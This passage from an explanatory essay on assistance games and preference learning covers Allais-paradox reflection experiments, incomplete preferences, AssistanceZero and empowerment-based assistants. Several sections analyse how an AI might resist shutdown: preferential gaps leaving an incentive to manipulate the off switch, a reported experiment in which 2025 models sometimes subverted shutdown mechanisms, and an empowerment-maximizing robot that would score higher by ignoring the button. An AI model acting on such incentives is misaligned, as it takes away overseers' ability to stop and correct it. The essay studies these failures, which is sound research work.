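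Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the proof that behaviour alone cannot reveal a reward function, starts from smaller pieces. In an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he locates preferences in the small mental models that people use to compare outcomes. Someone who would like to take a friend to a film has in mind the film, herself and the friend, and almost nothing else. Armstrong calls this a partial preference, because it doesn't determine what she would want in other circumstances. An AI would collect a person's partial preferences and combine them into one utility function by these rules:

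- It adds together her preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. Few of them are exactly opposed, so adding them removes most contradictions.
- It combines her preferences about her own identity, such as wanting to believe only what is true, by a smoother method that prevents any of them from losing too much. Armstrong thinks these preferences are more fragile.
- It lets her views about her own preferences override these methods. If she has no such views, the defaults apply, so the procedure always produces an answer.

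All these versions make the robot's task harder, because the person no longer knows θ either. Her behaviour is evidence about θ only if the robot has a theory of how reflection would change her preferences.

### What people do when they see the conflict

In 1952, Maurice Allais put his two choice problems to the statistician Leonard Savage, whose answers broke one of his own axioms for expected utility. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, examine the reasoning that later led him to revise those answers. In the version with 100 tickets, his choice affects the payout on only 34. On those tickets, both problems offer the same choice between $2,400 for certain and 33 chances in 34 of winning $2,500. By Savage's principle, a form of the independence condition, he should therefore choose the same way in both. He concluded that he had "corrected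 an error", though he still felt the attraction of his first answers.

Allais did not think there was an error to correct. According to Mongin (2019), Allais regarded a rational person as someone who chooses reflectively and can defend her choices against an opponent. A prudent person may give great weight to certainty when one option offers it, and look for the better average when neither does. Mongin finds these reasons genuine, but thinks they show, by themselves, only that the choices need not be irrational.

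The economist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed a definition of rationality that makes this dispute testable. He calls behaviour rational for a person if she doesn't wish to change it after someone has shown her the analysis. Slovic and Tversky had already run a similar test in 1974, with 29 people and imaginary money. They showed Savage's argument to people who had broken his principle and Allais's argument to people who had obeyed it, then let everyone choose again. Some changed their answers, but the Allais pattern remained the most common.

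*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites a larger replication in which 147 people chose for real money. At first, 87 of them obeyed Savage's principle and 60 broke it. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 switched to obeying it. After reading Allais's argument, 33 of the 87 switched to breaking it, nearly all in the way Allais recommended. So the number who obeyed it barely changed, from 87 to 86. But the violations became more orderly. At the end, 50 people showed the Allais pattern and only 11 showed the reverse, which nobody has tried to justify. Reflection seems to have removed many of the violations that people couldn't defend and added some that they could.

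Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first showed 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, six rules for choosing between lotteries. Participants could have a rule applied automatically or choose for themselves. Under the transitivity rule, for example, someone who had chosen A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. About 85 per cent accepted each rule, compared with about 10 per cent for the opposite rules. The participants then made their own choices, and those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, the researchers showed them each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted, and let them change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

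| Rule that people had accepted and then broken | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Removing a rejected option should not change the choice | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the lottery with better chances of every higher prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

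In the few remaining cases, people did both or made changes that still broke the rule. When people had accepted an opposite rule and then broken it, they changed their choices to fit it in only 20 per cent of conflicts and dropped the rule in 35 per cent, so they weren't simply obeying whatever rule was on the screen.

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of the six rules are mistakes by people's own standards. Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data one rule at a time and found that this holds reliably for only two, transitivity and the rule about rejected options. People corrected their choices to fit these two rules clearly more often than to fit their opposites. They then tested the rule about rejected options on 451 new people online. Those who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite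 rule. This supports the original finding, but the effect is much smaller. About half of the participants also accepted the opposite rule, so many of them may not have understood what they were accepting.

The evidence that people correct violations of independence on reflection is weak. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran an online experiment with 500 people. Those whose choices broke independence changed them to fit it in 31 per cent of conflicts, and those whose choices broke the opposite rule changed them to fit that rule equally often. People who scored below average on a reasoning test were more likely to change their choices (36 per cent) than to drop independence (17 per cent), while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. If careful thought led people to expected utility, we would expect the better reasoners to be the ones keeping independence.

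People can leave a conflict alone without defending it, though. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to see why a choice breaks a complicated rule even after an explanation. The last row of the table supports this, since hardly anyone would knowingly take a lottery with worse chances. Tiredness also matters. When a version of the experiment gave people more conflicts to resolve, they left 33 per cent of their first ones alone and 65 per cent of their last.

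These results suggest that people would like to have a ranking without loops. But an assistance robot needs numbers as well as a ranking, and those numbers depend on independence, the axiom on which reflection does least to produce agreement. None of the experiments tested completeness, because participants had to choose a lottery each time. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of studies in this line of research, and those described here used small sums of money. They are weak evidence for how someone's views about her career or her medical care would develop.

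### Losing money in a loop

Some theorists argue that people must become coherent to avoid wasting what they have. If the car buyer whose preferences form a loop will pay $100 for each improvement, a dealer can swap her A for B, her B for C and her C for A. She then has the car she started with and is $300 poorer. Decision theorists call this a money pump. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong gives this kind of loss as one reason for wanting a utility function, since without one "you just lose value". He expects that people who gain more control over their own minds will push themselves towards utility functions for the same reason.

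The argument gives the buyer a good reason to give up one of her three preferences, but no reason to choose one over another. If she gives up her preference for A over C, her ranking becomes C, B, A. If she gives up B over A, it becomes A, C, B, and if she gives up C over B, it becomes B, A, C. Each car comes first in one of these rankings. Dietrich and colleagues make the general point that correcting someone's preferences requires finding the faulty step in their thinking, and that a loop shows only that there is one.

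A person can also lose money because of gaps in her preferences. Suppose Jane has an offer to train as a singer with a $100 bonus. She has no preference between that and training as an astronaut, so she might agree to swap. She also has no preference between training as an astronaut and training as a singer without the bonus, so she might swap again. She would then have her original offer without the $100, even though each swap was acceptable to her.

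Jane can prevent this without ranking the two careers. Philosophers have proposed that people like her should never accept an option worse than one they have already given up. Jane can still take the astronaut's place, but she then refuses to swap it for singing without the bonus, because she has already given up singing with the bonus. She has to remember her past offers, because what she accepts now depends on them. But she never ends up with something she likes less than what she could have kept, and her preferences remain incomplete.

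Theorists have used a similar argument in favour of independence. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Suppose someone with these preferences has a 25 per cent chance of reaching a final round, where she can have either the certain 3,000 or the 80 per cent gamble. Beforehand, the gamble looks to her like a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, so she would pay a little to reserve it. If she reached the final round, she would pay again to switch to the certain 3,000, which she could have had without paying at all.

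Mongin reports that the economist Mark Machina answered such arguments by rejecting one of their assumptions about how people should make choices in stages. Machina held that risks can still matter to someone after she has survived them. She can therefore keep to the gamble she planned, and pays at most once. Like Jane's rule, this prevents the loss without making her maximize the average value of a utility function.

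The threat from traders is also limited in practice. A dealer has to know about the loop in someone's preferences to exploit it, and most people would notice that they were buying the same car twice. A capable assistant that learned someone's inconsistencies in detail would be a more serious danger. But a robot can protect a person from exploitation by warning them about the loop, without deciding how they should repair it.

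### Is there a rational person underneath?

Economists who advise governments, like designers of assistance games, want to give people what they prefer, but people's choices conflict. A common response is to treat the conflicts as errors and reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this method assumes each person contains a rational agent with coherent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants.

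One argument they criticize is the case for nudging people in a cafeteria. A customer might take cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is at the front. She may know the health effects of both and reason without error, but find cake more appealing when she sees it first. Even if we gave her perfect information, attention and self-control, we would have no reason to expect one fixed preference between cake and fruit, because her changing appetite was not a mistake.

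Dietrich and colleagues add that economists who rely on error-free reasoning have generally not explained what it would involve. They think that Savage, who did explain his own reasoning, had a coherent idea of error. But he reached his corrected preference by thinking the problem through, which doesn't show that an observer could have identified the correction in advance. A robot that serves idealized preferences has to identify such corrections whenever it acts before the person has finished thinking.

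Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends the method by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Beck argues that economists can explain corrected preferences in terms of structural rationality, which doesn't require a rational agent inside anyone's head. This is a good answer to the psychological objection, but more than one set of preferences can fit together. The customer would be coherent whether she settled on preferring cake or fruit. Coherence gives her a reason to settle on one, but until she does, a robot has no basis for saying which preference is hers.

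A defender could preserve θ by recording the display in the state, with the usual loss of predictive power.

Idealization works best where the error is clear. Lonnie was wrong about his body, and Oprea's participants were wrong when they valued a guaranteed $22.50 at some other amount. Almost everyone would accept these corrections, and the robot can work out the right answer without knowing much about the person. The method gets weaker the more the supposed error concerns how much something should matter to the person, rather than facts or arithmetic.

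### Different routes, different endpoints

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in his 2021 essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values* that there may be no single answer to what someone would want on reflection. She could read the same books in a different order, talk to different people or think for ten years instead of one, and come to care about different things. Each resulting version of her might be well informed, consistent and happy with the way she reached her values.

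The experiment with 147 people offers some small-scale evidence of this. About half of the people who read Savage's argument changed their choices to agree with it, and more than a third of those who read Allais's changed theirs in the opposite direction. They may have been following whatever advice they were given. But in a related experiment, people who read both arguments were about as likely to change their choices as people who read only the argument against their own choice, so following advice is probably not the main explanation.

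Somebody also has to choose the procedure for reflection. The woman who likes cheap wine ends up with different bottles under Harsanyi's and Railton's definitions, and her choices and present wishes may not favour either one. She could reflect on which procedure to use, but she would have to choose a procedure for that reflection too. Carlsmith suggests that in the end a person may have to decide what to value, because there is nothing further to find out.

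Armstrong would stay close to what people value now. He distrusts reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's preferences and her views about her preferences all agree, because very simple preferences reach it most easily. Someone who is indifferent between all outcomes, for example, is perfectly consistent. If many different minds ended up with the same values, Armstrong would suspect that the process had thrown away most of what they cared about. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wanted an AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes converge.

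Armstrong's own procedure still depends on its designer, who decides which preferences to add and which to combine more gently. He accepts that contradictions are the easier part of the problem and that the hardest cases are those people have never considered. For example, an elected leader who starts to govern as an authoritarian partly resembles a tyrant, whom people should resist, and partly a bad politician, whom they should vote out. Someone who has never faced this mixture may have no preference about what to do. For this reason, Armstrong wants an AI to avoid futures so strange that our moral categories stop working.

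Idealization also weakens the person's control over the robot. Wright imagines someone who refuses a medical treatment because she fears the pain, although she knows it would be good for her. A machine that serves her preferences over future lives might infer that she really wants the treatment and force or trick her into it. Russell could reply that being forced is part of the life the machine would be choosing for her, and that she may strongly prefer a life in which she isn't forced. Wright anticipates this reply and objects that the machine would then be treating her, at best, like a child who won't take her medicine.

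The off-switch game lets us quantify this worry. If mistakes in either direction are equally bad, a robot that is 95 per cent sure her reflective self would choose the treatment should accept her refusal only if her choices match those of her reflective self more than 95 per cent of the time. If θ were defined as what she now chooses, the robot should accept her refusal.

However, different endpoints matter only if they call for different actions. Suppose reflection could lead the office worker to weight paperclips at 0.6 or 0.9, depending on the route. The robot should make 90 paperclips either way, so it doesn't need to know which route she would take. But if the endpoints were as far apart as her trade-offs at home and at the office, the best batch for one would be the worst for the other. Russell argues similarly, in the passage that Gardels reprints, that human survival is not a moral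 dilemma and that machines could resolve most real dilemmas the wrong way without causing a catastrophe.

Divergence is also fairly harmless if the person does the reflecting herself. Someone who becomes a doctor after a conversation with one teacher might have become a lawyer after a conversation with another, and we don't usually think either teacher wronged her. It would be different if a machine had chosen the teacher because doctors were easier to satisfy. The risk is greatest when a robot acts on a prediction of where her reflection will end before she has thought about the matter, and does something she can't reverse. A prediction based on a different line of reflection might have described her just as well, and she would have lost the chance to follow it.

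## Can a machine assist people without assuming a single reward function?

A designer who doubts that a single reward function θ fits a person can use θ to describe less about the person, replace it with a range of reward functions, or give the machine a different target. The safety argument for assistance games is that a robot lets a person stop it because her decision is evidence about θ, so any of these changes also affects that argument.

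### A reward for one task

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, solved a far larger assistance game than earlier researchers had. An assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 spaces. θ is the finished house, specified by the type of block that belongs in each space. Only the player sees it, as a transparent blueprint. Each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, their shared reward increases by 1 point, and each mistake subtracts 1. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

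A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this game. Its assistant didn't know which house the player wanted and got most of its early blocks wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The AssistanceZero algorithm instead uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each space and what the player will do next, and a separate search procedure to plan from these predictions.

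The assistant also needed a simulated player to train with. The researchers recorded five people building houses, 18 times in all, and got the best results from a model that combined imitation of these people with planning. They also tried simulated players that pursued the reward either as well as they could or with roughly Boltzmann-rational noise. These predicted real players' actions poorly, and the assistants trained with them performed worst. So even when the person has a θ and can see it, Boltzmann rationality can poorly describe how she pursues it.

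With the best simulated player, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and cut the player's own actions from 245 to 179. The researchers then asked 16 people to build a house five times, once for practice and then, in random order, alone and with each of three helpers. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper. They also needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero could infer that others were wrong and remove them too.

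Helping a player build this house is much easier than helping someone with her life. The experimenters chose the house and showed it to the player, so θ existed, she knew it, and it stayed the same. Every block was right or wrong and counted equally, so she never had to weigh a window against a wall. The assistant could undo a mistake by removing a block. Someone designing her own house might change her mind about the roof once she saw the walls, and nobody has a blueprint of the career or friendships she should end up with.

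Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward function can suit narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing maths homework, where people are usually willing to trade their values off against one another. But they add that the machine must be narrow too, because one that adds up rewards across many tasks has an incentive to steer the user towards whichever task gives the most reward. They suggest giving the machine a complete ranking of outcomes within each sequence of tasks but preferential gaps between sequences, though they admit it is unclear how to build this at scale.

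Such gaps in a machine's preferences may not completely remove its incentive to interfere with its off switch. Suppose a machine has no preference between finishing a job and having the user stop it. Nine jobs in ten go well, and the user stops half of all jobs at random. The machine then finishes a good job 45 per cent of the time and a bad one 5 per cent of the time. If it can influence when the user stops it, it can get the user to stop every bad job and about 44 per cent of the good ones. The user still stops it half the time, but it finishes a good job 50 per cent of the time and never finishes a bad one, so it has a reason to interfere.

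Within one task, the original argument for deference works because θ exists and the machine starts out unsure of it. Deference still fades as the machine learns, but this matters less because an assistant that overrules a player can do little worse than misplace some blocks. The assistant and the player must share the same reward, however. Laidlaw and colleagues note that an assistant rewarded only for the blocks it places could have an incentive to stop the player from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

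### A set of utility functions

The completeness axiom of utility theory says that people can always rank their options. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) quotes doubts about it from the theory's founders, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and from the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 found it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Without completeness, if a person's preferences over lotteries meet the other conditions, with a suitable form of continuity, a set of utility functions still represents those preferences. The person likes one option at least as much as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) describes this as unanimity among a family of complete rankings.

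Suppose the office worker welcomes any trade that gives her at least four paperclips for a staple, or at least four staples for a paperclip, and has no view on the trades in between. If paperclips have a weight of 0.2, four paperclips are worth one staple. If they have a weight of 0.8, one paperclip is worth four staples. She welcomes a trade exactly when both weights, and therefore all the weights between them, favour it.

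The general proof uses the same idea. Independence implies that her preference between two options depends only on the difference between them, and that if she welcomes several changes separately, she also welcomes any combination of them. If we plot the changes she welcomes, they fill a wedge. Straight cuts through the origin can carve out any such wedge, and each cut corresponds to one utility function. If her preferences are complete, one cut is enough, so a single utility function represents them.

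This represents Jane correctly. Singing with the bonus beats singing without it under every function, but it beats space travel only under some.

For the office worker, the set contains every weight from 0.2 to 0.8:

| The robot makes | Lowest worth to her | Highest worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 18 | 72 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 |
| 90 staples | 18 | 72 |

No batch beats another at every weight, so a robot that acts only when one option is better at every weight cannot choose between them. But it can still rule out some options. Every batch beats making nothing, and making 50 of each beats tossing a coin between 90 paperclips and 90 staples, which is worth 45 on average whatever the weight. So the robot should not pick at random just because her preferences are incomplete.

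The designer also has to decide when to rule out an option. If the mixed batch contained only 40 of each, neither of the other batches would beat it at every weight, but at any given weight at least one of them would. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* describes one rule that would keep this batch and another that would reject it.

A robot that maximizes the worst case makes 50 of each, because that guarantees her a value of 50 and the other batches guarantee only 18. This choice looks sensible, but the rule can be far too cautious. If the mixed batch contained 20 of each, the robot would still choose it, although 90 paperclips would be worth more to her at every weight on paperclips above 0.22.

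The worst case also depends on arbitrary units. Multiplying every value at the weight of 0.2 by ten describes the same preferences, but the three batches, in the order of the table, are then worth 180, 500 and 720 at that weight. At a weight of 0.8 they are still worth 72, 50 and 18. If the robot considers only these two weights, each batch's worst case is now its value at 0.8, so the robot makes 90 paperclips. The unanimity rule doesn't have this problem, because it never compares numbers from different functions.

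The theorem drops only completeness, so the approach fails for people who violate the other conditions. No set of functions can represent the car buyer's circular preferences, because preferences shared by every function in a set are never circular. No set can represent the usual Allais choices either, because they violate independence. The robot also has to learn the boundaries of the set, and the worker may be as unsure whether her limit is 0.8 or 0.7 as she would be about a single weight.

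### Who decides when the functions disagree

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that someone who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the robot, as Jane did when she gave inconsistent answers about singing lessons. The robot may then stop deferring to her. They conclude that the robot has to allow for incomplete preferences.

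Knowing about the gap is not enough to make the robot defer. Under the unanimity rule, it has no reason to overrule the office worker's choice among the three batches or to wait for her to choose. Under the worst-case rule, it has a reason not to wait, because she might pick 90 paperclips on a whim, which could be worth only 18 to her, while the robot can guarantee 50 by making the mixed batch. The designer has to add a rule that the person decides whenever the functions disagree.

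Benavoli and colleagues add a stronger rule for shutdown, which they call lexical priority. The robot first compares its options by whether they obey a shutdown order and considers the task only to break ties, so no gain on the task can justify disobeying. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly builds deference from separate safety utilities. These designs no longer need the person to be reliable. But a car that puts every shutdown order first would also obey the toddler, unless its designer specified whose orders count.

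### The reasons behind preferences

A set of utility functions can represent the fact that Jane can't rank two careers, but not why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a machine needs to know people's reasons to predict what they would want in new situations. Suppose two shoppers buy free-range eggs, one because she cares about hens and the other because she likes the taste. Their purchases are identical, but only the first shopper is likely to care whether her pillow contains feathers from badly treated ducks.

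They propose modelling a decision in three stages:

1. *Evaluate.* Each of the person's values, such as honesty, beauty or health, gives its own rating or ranking of the options.
2. *Commensurate.* She weighs these against one another as far as she can in that context, which may leave some options unranked.
3. *Decide.* She acts on the resulting ranking, even if it has gaps.

In a supermarket, the second stage is easy because most people can trade quality against price. But Jane might judge that singing offers more freedom and space travel more adventure, and then be unable to weigh freedom against adventure. She still has to choose, but a robot that models the stages separately won't mistake her choice for a ranking. The model also allows for constructed preferences, since she weighs these values when she faces the choice.

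This model assumes only that people's values are more stable than the preferences they build from them, which is a weaker assumption than a stable θ. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present the model as a research proposal and do not test it experimentally.

It also gives the robot more to infer. A shopper who buys the cheap wine may think the expensive one is no better, or may think it is better but care more about the price. The robot still has to separate the planner from the reward function, now with an extra hidden stage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that choices alone may not reveal people's values, and suggest using language models, which learn from text how people use words such as "helpful" and "honest".

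### The norms of a good assistant

A machine can know someone's values and still not know what to do when they conflict or change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow the norms of a good assistant instead of trying to satisfy the user's preferences as fully as possible. In their account, a good assistant admits what it doesn't know about a person and is careful about applying her preferences from one setting to another. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without taking a side. It lets her values change but does not manipulate them, and it may refuse to harm others. This assistant would explain both careers to Jane and ask the office worker about her trade-offs at home before making anything there.

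They argue that developers already do something similar. People who rate a language model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than saying what they personally want. The reward model therefore approximates a shared standard. If so, averaging across raters makes more sense than averaging private tastes. *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes up the argument that norms suited to a role may sometimes override preferences.

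A defender of assistance games could reply that these norms are preferences too. If people want helpers who respect a refusal, θ can formally include preferences about how the machine helps as well as what it achieves. But few everyday choices reveal such preferences, so the designer would probably have to write them in. In practice, this would be close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose.

The objection that somebody has to choose the norms is harder to answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that everyone with a stake should negotiate them, which turns a question about one person's psychology into a political one. The norms also leave difficult judgements to the machine. They forbid manipulation but don't define exactly when persuading someone to try a strawberry becomes manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that an assistant might dissuade an angry user from acting "against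 their better nature". The machine would then have to decide which of her wishes belong to her better nature, much like the economists who look for a rational agent inside each person. The assistant also still has to learn what each user wants, so it may still need θ for particular tasks.

On this approach, the assistant has a direct reason to defer, because respecting Jane's refusal is part of its role. But training a machine on such norms doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models learned, partway through a series of tasks, that continuing would lead to their shutdown. Several leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt,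 which developers typically intend to take priority.

### Widening what a person can do

Another approach is to help people without working out what they want. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an assistant should increase a person's empowerment, or her ability to affect her surroundings through her actions. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers and colleagues, 2024) develops a version that works in more complicated settings.

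Empowerment measures how much a person's action now determines what happens later. Suppose a woman is equally likely to take the left or the right door, and each leads to a different room. Her choice determines which of the two rooms she ends up in, so her empowerment is 1 bit. If both doors lead to the same room, her empowerment is 0. If each door leads to the wrong room 10 per cent of the time, it is about 0.53 bits. If a robot clears a third door to another room, and she then uses all three equally often, her empowerment rises from 1 bit to about 1.58. The robot can do this without any information about which room she wants.

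Myers and colleagues tested their assistant in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game, with a simulated partner that imitated human players. The table gives average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Their empowerment method | Inferring the partner's reward | Earlier empowerment method | Moving at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
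| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Myers and colleagues' method did best in every kitchen. But they compared it with only one way of inferring rewards, which did worse than random movement in the cramped room, so the result is weak evidence against inference in general. AssistanceZero successfully inferred its partner's goal in a harder game and with real people, whom Myers and colleagues did not test.

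They also prove a link between empowerment and reward. For a sufficiently long horizon,

√(empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × (the person's average reward)

where β is her rationality in the Boltzmann formula and e is about 2.718. Raising her empowerment therefore raises a minimum level for her average reward, although the reward itself need not rise. The proof assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational and has a reward function. The average is over all possible reward functions, with every way of spreading reward across the states of the world equally likely. The robot no longer has to infer θ, but the guarantee still assumes that one exists, and it gives goals that nobody has as much weight as common ones.

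Empowerment can also conflict with what a person wants. Myers and colleagues warn that having a child leaves a couple with fewer options for holidays, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason. An assistant might keep Jane from committing to either career, because years of training would close off other possibilities. Myers and colleagues' measure also depends on what the person does. If the woman always takes the left door, her action gives no new information and her empowerment is 0, so the robot gains nothing by keeping the right door open in case she changes her mind.

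The designer still makes value judgements when describing the world to the robot. If the description distinguishes rooms by wall colour, the robot will count a choice of colours as control. If it leaves out whether the woman is lonely, the robot will ignore her ability to see friends.

Later work changes the original measure. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) avoids learning people's actual goals, arguing that preferences change and cannot be identified from behaviour. It defines power as the ability to bring about whatever conditions a person might want. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) argues that the original measure ignores the limits on people's reasoning and whether they achieve their goals. It also extends the objective to many people and combines their power in a way meant to be fair.

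Combining people's power matters because empowering one person can weaken another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated an assistant that moved boxes for a user while a bystander pursued goals in the same space. Maximizing the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27 to 96 per cent of the randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions. The paper compares this to a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to plan their work.

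Empowerment gives the robot a reason to leave its off switch working. If the switch reliably stops the robot, it gives the person one more way to affect what happens, so disabling it would reduce her control. Unlike the reason in the off-switch game, this one does not depend on her being right about when to stop the robot.

But the robot also counts the control she would lose without its help. Suppose she is equally likely to press the button tomorrow or leave it alone, so a working button gives her 1 bit of control. If the robot's help would add half a bit on each of the ten days after that, she would lose 5 bits if it shut down. She presses the button half the time, so if the robot obeys it, she loses 2.5 bits on average and gains 1. The robot would score higher by ignoring the button, and the more useful its help is, the stronger its reason to do so.
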